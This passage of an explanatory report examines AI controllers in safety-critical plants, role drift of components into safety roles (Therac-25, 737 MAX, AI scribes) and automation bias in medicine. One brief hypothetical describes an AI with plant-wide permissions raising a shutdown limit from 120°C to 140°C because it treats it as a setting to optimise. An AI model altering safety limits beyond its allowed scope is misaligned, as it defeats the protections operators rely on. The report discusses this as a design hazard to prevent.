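| AI, with one demand in ten developing too fast for the shutdown valve | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

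In the last case, accidents are a thousand times as frequent as with the old controller, although the shutdown device is the same and would pass the same tests. The old controller might have changed the flow of raw material slowly enough that the valve always had time to close. An AI that made sudden changes because they were profitable would place demands on the valve that nobody had considered when assessing it.

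The multiplication is therefore valid only if the probability of failure applies to the demands the AI causes, and if those demands are rare compared with the tests that reveal a broken shutdown. Suppose a valve sticks about once in 500 years and staff test it every year. On average, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months, so the chance that it is stuck at any given moment is about 0.001. If the AI caused 100 demands a year, multiplying would give one accident every ten years. But if sticking is the only way the valve fails, accidents cannot happen more often than it sticks, so the correct rate is about one in 500 years. When a function faces more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

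Winther and Fredriksen's view that the AI's odd behaviour is a reliability problem therefore holds only while the number and kind of demands on the shutdown stay within what its assurance case assumed. An owner can check this by recording every approach to the limit, handover to the old logic and shutdown, and comparing the counts with the assumption. Handovers happen more often than shutdowns, so a rise in them can reveal trouble early.

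### Shared causes

A protective layer does little against a fault it shares with the AI, such as mud on a camera that both use. Separate sensors only partly solve this, because a technician who calibrates two thermometers against the same faulty instrument will make both wrong.

Sharing a power supply between the AI and the safety system matters less if losing power leads to a safe state. Many shutdown valves have a spring that closes them when the current stops, so a power cut halts the plant. A voltage surge could be worse if it made the AI's computer send erratic commands and also damaged the circuit that should release the valve.

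Software can link systems that look separate on a drawing. The controller and the shutdown system may use the same operating system and receive the same faulty update. An AI with permission to change settings across the plant's network might raise the shutdown limit from 120°C to 140°C because it treats the limit as another setting to optimise. Engineers can prevent such a change by making the connection one-way, so that the shutdown system can act on the plant but receives nothing from the AI.

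The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expect the established remedies of diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation to still apply to AI. These remedies keep safety from depending wholly on one element. The regulators also advise using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, because engineers can analyse a simpler technology's failures more completely.

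### Hazards the monitor cannot observe

A monitor protects only against what it measures. The plant's shutdown responds to temperature, so it would do nothing if the AI held the vessel at its target of 80°C but mixed the ingredients in a ratio that produced a toxic gas. If the old controller never varied the ratio, the people who did the original hazard analysis had no reason to require a gas detector. When the AI gains control over something new, the owner has to repeat the analysis and may have to add a protection.

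A monitor that checks only a few seconds ahead can also miss dangers that build up slowly. A drone could avoid every obstacle and still fly too far to return on its battery. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, run-time checks have mostly covered immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. The paper proposes also checking whether high-level commands leave the vehicle able to complete its journey within its remaining budget.

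### When there is no safe state to fall back on

Protective layers work best where stopping is safe. A railway can set its signals to red, and a chemical plant can cut off its raw material. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying, which is much harder. A reactor needs cooling for a long time after it shuts down. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Fukushima as a reminder that completing a shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

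Stopping can also move the danger to other people. Bloomfield and Rushby cite San Francisco's reports of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A car that stops whenever its monitor is unsure may protect its passengers but delay an ambulance.

The three nuclear regulators acknowledge that in some uses, conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that these may be so severe that using the AI would be very hard to justify. In those cases the AI has a safety role, and its owner either needs evidence about the AI itself or has to change the task so that a fallback exists.

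### An AI-controlled distillation column

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used this kind of design for more than four years. The plant, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation could not both keep the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat.

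The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the plant's then owner, JSR, began a project in August 2020 to have an AI control the valves. They trained the AI on a simulator instead of the real column, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers then checked its behaviour against past and live plant data. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

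From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours). Operators never had to take over manually, and no product fell outside specification. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations) and emergency shutdown stayed active, and operators could return to ordinary control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

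The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the AI. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40 per cent, measured against the steam used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. In 2026 an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

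All these figures come from companies with an interest in the AI's success. They are good evidence that an AI can do useful work for years under conventional limits, but much weaker evidence about safety. The published accounts do not include how often the interlocks or the emergency shutdown acted before and after the change, which an owner would need for the demand calculation. Even if the AI had caused no demand on the shutdown in four years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate would be 3/4, or 0.75 a year. The record also covers more than one version of the AI, because a revised model took over in April 2022.

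Yokogawa has since applied the same learning algorithm to a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a three-phase introduction that again began with simulator training and kept the plant's existing safety functions in place. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

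## How do components drift into safety roles?

A separate safety system keeps an AI out of a safety role only while that system stays in place and the AI keeps the job that engineers assessed, and both can change later. Role drift is a component's gradual or unnoticed move from a non-safety role into a safety role without the assurance that role requires. If an operator reviews the evidence and then moves an AI into a safety role, that is a promotion rather than drift, even if the decision is wrong. Role drift also differs from what AI engineers usually mean by drift, which is a decline in accuracy as conditions change, because a component can move into a safety role while its accuracy stays the same.

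The chemical plant's report sorter, which puts maintenance reports in an urgent or a routine queue, could get there by four routes.

| Route | What changes | What could happen to the report sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new place | The setting | A second plant adopts it, and staff there report gas leaks on the same form |
| Growth of scope or authority | What the AI does | The AI gains permission to close reports that it judges to be duplicates |
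| Removal of a backup | The protection around the AI | Engineers stop reading every original report within a day |
| A safety system starts to use the output | Who or what acts on the output | Scheduling software begins to set inspection dates for relief valves from the AI's urgency labels |

Only growth of scope or authority normally requires a change to the AI or its permissions. On the other routes, the code, version number and test results can all stay the same, so a team that reviews only software changes could miss the drift. People can also come to rely more on a tool when neither it nor the equipment around it has changed.

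### Reuse in a new place

People reuse a component partly because it already has a record. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has been used a lot, and say that a clean rewrite may be safer. The proposed move of a fire-detecting camera to a room full of safety equipment would be an example of such reuse.

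AI makes reuse easier because developers can adapt a model instead of copying it exactly. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advise considering the risks of "off-label use", in which a developer trains an AI to make decisions in one field and then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) for another. This changes both the model and its task, so the model's earlier performance record no longer matches either.

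### Removal of a backup: the Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, causing deaths and serious injuries. It ran on conventional software, not AI.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had worked with a French company on two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs that could run without a computer, and the companies had added one for convenience. They kept the standard hardware protection, which on the Therac-20 included mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. The software had close to a non-safety role because the hardware could stop a software error from harming the patient.

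AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware interlocks from its earlier machines. It kept some, but relied more on software for safety. One programmer had developed that software over several years from the Therac-6 program, which dated from 1972, and it shared routines with the Therac-20. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the shared routines until after the accidents.

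The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the deaths of Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Texas. The error had injured nobody on the older Therac-20 because that machine's interlocks limited its effects. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it is unusually direct evidence that a backup can keep a software error from injuring people.

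The Therac-20's record was weak evidence about its software. The interlocks would have prevented injuries whether the software was good or bad, so years without an injury did not show which it was. Any company that removes a backup because "the software has never hurt anyone" makes the mistake of crediting the software alone for a record that also depended on the backup.

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983. The analysis assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure. The quality assurance manager later told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time,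 the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 900 hours.

In November 1985, after two overdoses, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. The extensive design changes after the 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors.

### Growth of authority: the 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software that contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes, was not AI either. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

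The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, just over four times the original. Indonesia's final report on the first crash gave the same two figures and found that the new limit allowed much more movement than Boeing's original safety assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

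Even 2.5 degrees understates the change, because that limit applied to each activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that if a pilot corrected the stabiliser and the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, a faulty sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side of the aircraft. Automatic nose-down movements occurred more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight.

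Before the redesign, Boeing had classed unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This meant that it should be rare and could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. After March 2016, pilots repeated the assessment for the redesigned system in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard was still "major".

The simulator test was too narrow to support that conclusion. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions, which included that pilots would act immediately to relieve the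 force on the controls.

The class determined how much protection MCAS needed. In civil aviation, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had classed unintended movement as catastrophic, it could not have let one sensor trigger MCAS. AirInsight, an aviation trade publication, quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

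The pilot was therefore MCAS's main backup, and Boeing had evidence that this backup could fail. In July 2015 its engineers recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that a reaction slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic in a test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the redesign, which gave MCAS more authority. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Boeing still expected pilots to respond to an MCAS malfunction with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

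Boeing had also used MCAS before, on a military refuelling tanker. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX's version had none of these safeguards, so any engineers who were reassured by the tanker's record would have been relying on evidence from a different design.

MCAS became more important to safety without a matching increase in assurance. This is not exactly role drift, because MCAS could affect control of the aircraft from the start and so already had a safety role. But the same process could move a component from a non-safety role into a safety role.

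### When a safety system starts to use the output

The fourth route can be the hardest to notice, because the people who build the component may not be involved in the change. For example, a carmaker might switch a car's collision avoidance to the camera model that its cruise control already uses.

In a hypothetical medical case, an AI listens to a consultation and fills in the patient's list of current medicines, which the doctor is supposed to check. The clinic also has prescribing software that warns of dangerous combinations, using a list that staff enter by hand. To save work, the clinic has the software use the AI's list instead. One day a patient mentions taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The AI leaves it out and the doctor doesn't notice. When another doctor later prescribes a drug that can cause bleeding when taken with warfarin, the software gives no warning.

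Neither supplier has changed its product. The AI's error rate is the same, and the prescribing software still compares every new drug with the list. Before the two systems were connected, an AI omission did not affect the software's own list. Now an omission can also make the software's check fail, and the prescriber sees no warning, just as with a safe prescription.

### AI that takes medical notes

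Real products for taking medical notes are also moving closer to a safety role by gaining new functions. These products, known as AI scribes or ambient voice technology, turn a conversation between clinician and patient into a transcript, summary or letter. Many use large language models, which can suggest a diagnosis as easily as they can summarise a conversation.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out when a scribe becomes a medical device in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). It warns that a product may start without a medical purpose and become a device as its manufacturer adds features, and that manufacturers should check the rules at every change. The MHRA's examples, which are illustrations and not incidents, include these:

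| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Organises facts from the consultation into lists, such as current medicines, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without a clinician | Yes |

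The product with "insights" is a medical device even if the manufacturer calls it an administrative tool and warns that it does not replace ordinary diagnosis. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells health service organisations to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do and make sure it has the right certification.

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes how two companies brought questions about this boundary to a workshop in February 2026. TORTUS makes a scribe that it has declared a Class I device, the lowest risk class. It was difficult to define the point at which the scribe would stop supporting documentation and start supporting clinical decisions, which would probably put it in a higher class. An outside body has to certify devices in Class IIa and above. Numan treated its AI health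 coach as a wellness tool and planned to have it explain customers' blood tests. Participants thought this might turn the coach into a medical device.

These documented cases involve AI products close to a more critical role, but none is a case of role drift that hurt someone. Both companies were discussing the change with a regulator, so it was not going unnoticed.

Medical device status is also a poor guide to whether a scribe has a safety role. The MHRA's test depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, which unintended outputs alone do not change. A scribe may therefore remain outside the device rules even if it occasionally invents a diagnosis or leaves an allergy out of a summary, although the missing allergy could kill a patient if the clinician does not notice. Workshop participants cited allergy errors as an example of how the risk depends on what the AI is summarising.

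The device rules don't require suppliers to monitor the safety of products outside those rules after sale, so a supplier may be slow to learn that clinicians are using its product for something else. Workshop participants proposed ways to make all products used in healthcare more visible, including those that are not devices, though the workshop's report is not MHRA policy.

### Why organisations let it happen

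In an influential 1997 explanation, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation loses too much money; past the second, people have more work than they can manage; past the third, operations are unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it.

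Dropping the daily reading of original reports at the chemical plant would immediately and certainly save an hour a day. Suppose the reading catches a dangerous misfiled report once every two years on average. Without it, the plant has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through the next year with no such report, and even a misfiled report leads to an accident only if the valve is needed before someone repairs it. The manager who dropped the reading will probably be able to point to a year of saved time and no accidents.

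AECL and Boeing faced such pressures. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks and backups were not worth the expense. At Boeing, employees agreed in June 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Makers of AI scribes have the same incentive, since a product that moves into a higher class needs outside certification, though this does not show that any particular company has avoided certification. Competition can create similar pressure inside AI companies that use their own models.

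Rasmussen's account explains the direction of drift better than it explains why capable people accept each step. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan addressed that question in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, and that their idea of normal had changed.

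A component can drift into a safety role when people compare each change only with the arrangement just before it. If a plant makes five changes and each doubles the chance of missing a faulty valve, no single change may look alarming, but together they make a miss 32 times as likely. Someone would have to compare the fifth arrangement with the original assessment to notice the increase.

The two theories fit the accidents unevenly. Cost pressure is easy to find at Boeing, but the redesigned MCAS had no service record before certification, so there was no history of use that could have made a warning sign seem normal. Vaughan's engineers studied the warning signs and accepted the risk. AECL received warnings from hospitals but did not do this. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. By then a clinic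 in Ontario had notified it of an overdose, and a patient in Georgia had sued. Rasmussen's theory is also hard to test, because almost any accident can be described afterwards as crossing a boundary that nobody could see.

A more practical explanation is that often nobody is responsible for the change of role. Many people at Boeing and the FAA knew part of what had happened to MCAS. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the expanded design and that FAA staff had watched it in flight tests. But an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the expansion, and that information had reached disconnected groups within the FAA. By then the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. None of the 88 papers that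 Boeing and the FAA wrote on particular issues with the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

The problem can also lie in who decides what counts as a safety matter. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated MCAS activations, a Boeing engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. A colleague thought it was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. This later happened in both crashes.

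Responsibility for an AI scribe may be spread even more widely. One company trains the language model, another builds the scribe, a hospital connects it to patient records and a clinician decides how closely to check its output. The MHRA makes the manufacturer responsible for reassessing the product when its purpose changes. If the hospital causes the change, the manufacturer may not know that the product needs reassessing.

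### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports prove that a route to harm exists and can explain it in detail. But investigators study a machine because it has hurt someone, so their reports don't show how likely the harm was. Suppose ten companies have accidents after removing a backup. The risk was 1 per cent if 1,000 companies removed one and 0.05 per cent if 20,000 did, but the ten reports could be the same in either case.

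AECL installed only 11 Therac-25 machines, and they delivered six overdoses, an appalling record for that design. This record does not show how often other manufacturers removed interlocks without hurting anyone, or how often machines with a complete set of interlocks injured patients.

Investigators also read the evidence knowing that an accident happened. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received about 600,000 pages of records, including a December 2015 email in which a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Hindsight makes the question look decisive. Engineers on successful projects ask such questions too, but nobody searches their email afterwards. To learn whether ignored doubts predict accidents, researchers would have to search the records of successful projects in the same way.

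These records have limits. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software. She and Turner relied on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files, and warned that they might have missed some factors. The staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report on the MAX. The report's figures for MCAS's authority are more reliable than its judgments about motive, because they come from Boeing's engineering documents and agree with Indonesia's investigation. The FAA never finalised its internal review, which found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules.

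A survey that includes products whether or not they have failed avoids the bias of studying only accidents. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint, covers 118 AI scribes offered to British clinicians in November 2025. Only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I medical devices. The other 109 were not necessarily breaking the rules, since under the MHRA's later guidance a tool that only transcribes or summarises need not be a medical device. The review examined suppliers' claims, not how clinicians used the products, so it cannot show how many were used in a role their makers never assessed.

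*AVT* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has launched an investigation that touches on AI scribes. The investigation may show how hospitals use these tools, but to estimate how often scribes drift into safety roles, researchers would need to take a random sample of hospitals and compare how staff use each scribe's notes with the purpose its supplier declared.

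## When does reliance make an advisory tool safety-critical?

An advisory tool can also drift into a safety role without any technical change. This can happen when its users no longer act as a safeguard against its errors, because they have stopped checking its output or no longer have the skills or staff to work without it.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission say that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and readily see when one malfunctions, but they have little to check an opaque AI's output against. Some operators may second-guess everything the AI does. Others may become complacent and stop monitoring it because it usually works well, at which point they are "no longer an effective backup".

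Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. An engineer makes the first kind of error by shutting a healthy valve on an AI's recommendation, and the second by walking past a leak because the AI raised no alarm.

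### When the tool and the person both miss a hazard

If a person acts on every hazard that a tool finds, a hazard goes unnoticed only when the tool misses it and the person then misses it too:

chance that both miss = chance that the tool misses × chance that the person misses what the tool missed.

The second factor equals the person's ordinary miss rate only if the person searches as carefully as before and the tool's misses are no harder to spot than other hazards. People often assume the two are equal when these conditions don't hold. The figures in this table are invented.

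| Situation | Tool misses | Person misses what the tool missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | – | – | 5 per cent |
| Tool, with an independent person | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Tool, with a person who relies on it | 2 per cent | 80 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| The same, after conditions change | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 8 per cent |

Reliance makes the miss rate 16 times higher than it would be with an independent check, but 1.6 per cent is still much better than the person's 5 per cent alone. A manager who compares results before and after the tool arrived will see an improvement and has no obvious reason to look further. But the person now catches only one in five of the tool's misses instead of 19 in 20, so the result depends almost entirely on the tool.

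The danger appears when the tool gets worse, for example because a plant changes its cameras. Once the tool misses more than 6.25 per cent of hazards, the person and tool together miss more than the 5 per cent that the person used to miss alone. If the tool misses 10 per cent, together they miss 8 per cent. Switching the tool off would bring the rate back to 5 per cent, but only if the person still has the old skill. If the person's own miss rate has risen to 8 per cent, switching the tool off would not reduce the number of missed hazards.

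Even when people don't rely on an advisory tool, their errors and the tool's are unlikely to be fully independent, because some cases are hard for both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured something close to this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, and a computer randomly decided whether the doctor could see its suggestions.

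Doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions included the right diagnosis among up to three answers in 74.6 per cent of cases, against 62.3 per cent without them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, their first answer matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases. Doctors who could not see the suggestion gave the same wrong answer in 38.8 per cent. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The 38.8 per cent still matters for the calculation because it suggests that a plant or hospital could eliminate reliance and fall well short of an independent check.

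### Do people notice wrong advice?

A 2023 experiment suggests that people given wrong advice can err as often as 80 per cent of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced ones did better, but still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. These results somewhat overstate the damage, because they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, and right advice may have raised the higher score in each group.

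Later work with language models suggests the same. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, they worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who had taken the course were therefore still vulnerable to flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

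Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than having no tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved decisions, but incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. According to the review, people also defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a problem for safety work because people most want help with judgments they find hard to check.

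Professional training offers some protection against automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised experiment on breast imaging, doctors at the higher of two training levels had about a tenth of the odds of showing this bias compared with those at the lower level. The sample was small, and the doctors read written case descriptions, not images. Together with the 2023 result, this suggests that an operator should not assume a junior employee checks a tool as well as the senior colleagues who first tried it.

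In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the advice and tested people on a limited number of cases. The results show that people often fail to reject wrong advice, but not how often they would fail after two years with a tool that is nearly always right. Vigilance might decline further, or staff might learn where the tool tends to fail.

### Do people lose the skill to work without the tool?

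The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those performed on days when it was off in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

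Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If 40 per cent of patients had an adenoma (a figure chosen for illustration), the endoscopists would have found none in 29 per cent of those patients before the AI was introduced, and in 44 per cent afterwards on days without it.

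The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it.

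Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detection were about 31 per cent lower. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centres also had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, which may have mattered if the endoscopists were busier. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

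Even with AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had any AI. The tool may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill. Alternatively, fewer of the new patients may have had adenomas, which would explain some of the apparent loss of skill. The difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does little to settle which explanation is right.

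Critics and supporters debated the finding in the same journal that December. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", meaning that clinicians practise one part of a task less and give more attention to others. They considered this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

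Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

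| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

Neither group's odds of detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced group, the interval ran from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher, so a modest loss remains possible. The inexperienced group is harder to judge, because three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained more than a year of experience since the first.

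The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would ease concerns about permanent damage more than concerns about outages, when staff have to cope from the first hour, before any lost skill could return.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in the detection rate without AI over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. Endoscopists who had started with high rates kept improving. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss. Henry and East's letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that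 endoscopists had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the tool might distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it, and says unmeasured differences between patients are the more likely explanation.

Lasting loss of skill is therefore unproven, and there is stronger evidence that people accept wrong advice uncritically. An operator can have reason to be concerned about an advisory tool even if it causes no lasting loss of skill, because an endoscopist whose skill is undiminished can still overlook a growth while waiting for the AI to mark it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, whose letter appeared beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes over significantly less of the bowel wall when the AI was running.

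### How well do the remedies work?

Showing users how uncertain a tool is could help them decide when to check its output more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in January 2026, tests this with ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians learn the model's baseline accuracy and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The researchers examine whether this leads physicians to accept fewer of the model's wrong recommendations.

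Such a signal can help only if it appears when the tool is wrong. In the invented example, suppose the signal appears for half of the hazards that the tool misses, and people who see it miss only 5 per cent of those. The chance that both the tool and the person miss a hazard then falls from 1.6 to 0.85 per cent. But a change in conditions can make both the tool and the signal less reliable. If the tool then misses 10 per cent of hazards and the signal appears for only a tenth of those, the pair still misses 7.25 per cent of hazards. A detection tool also cannot attach a warning to a hazard it has not detected, so it would have to warn about the conditions instead, such as a dirty lens or a part of the scene that the camera never covered.

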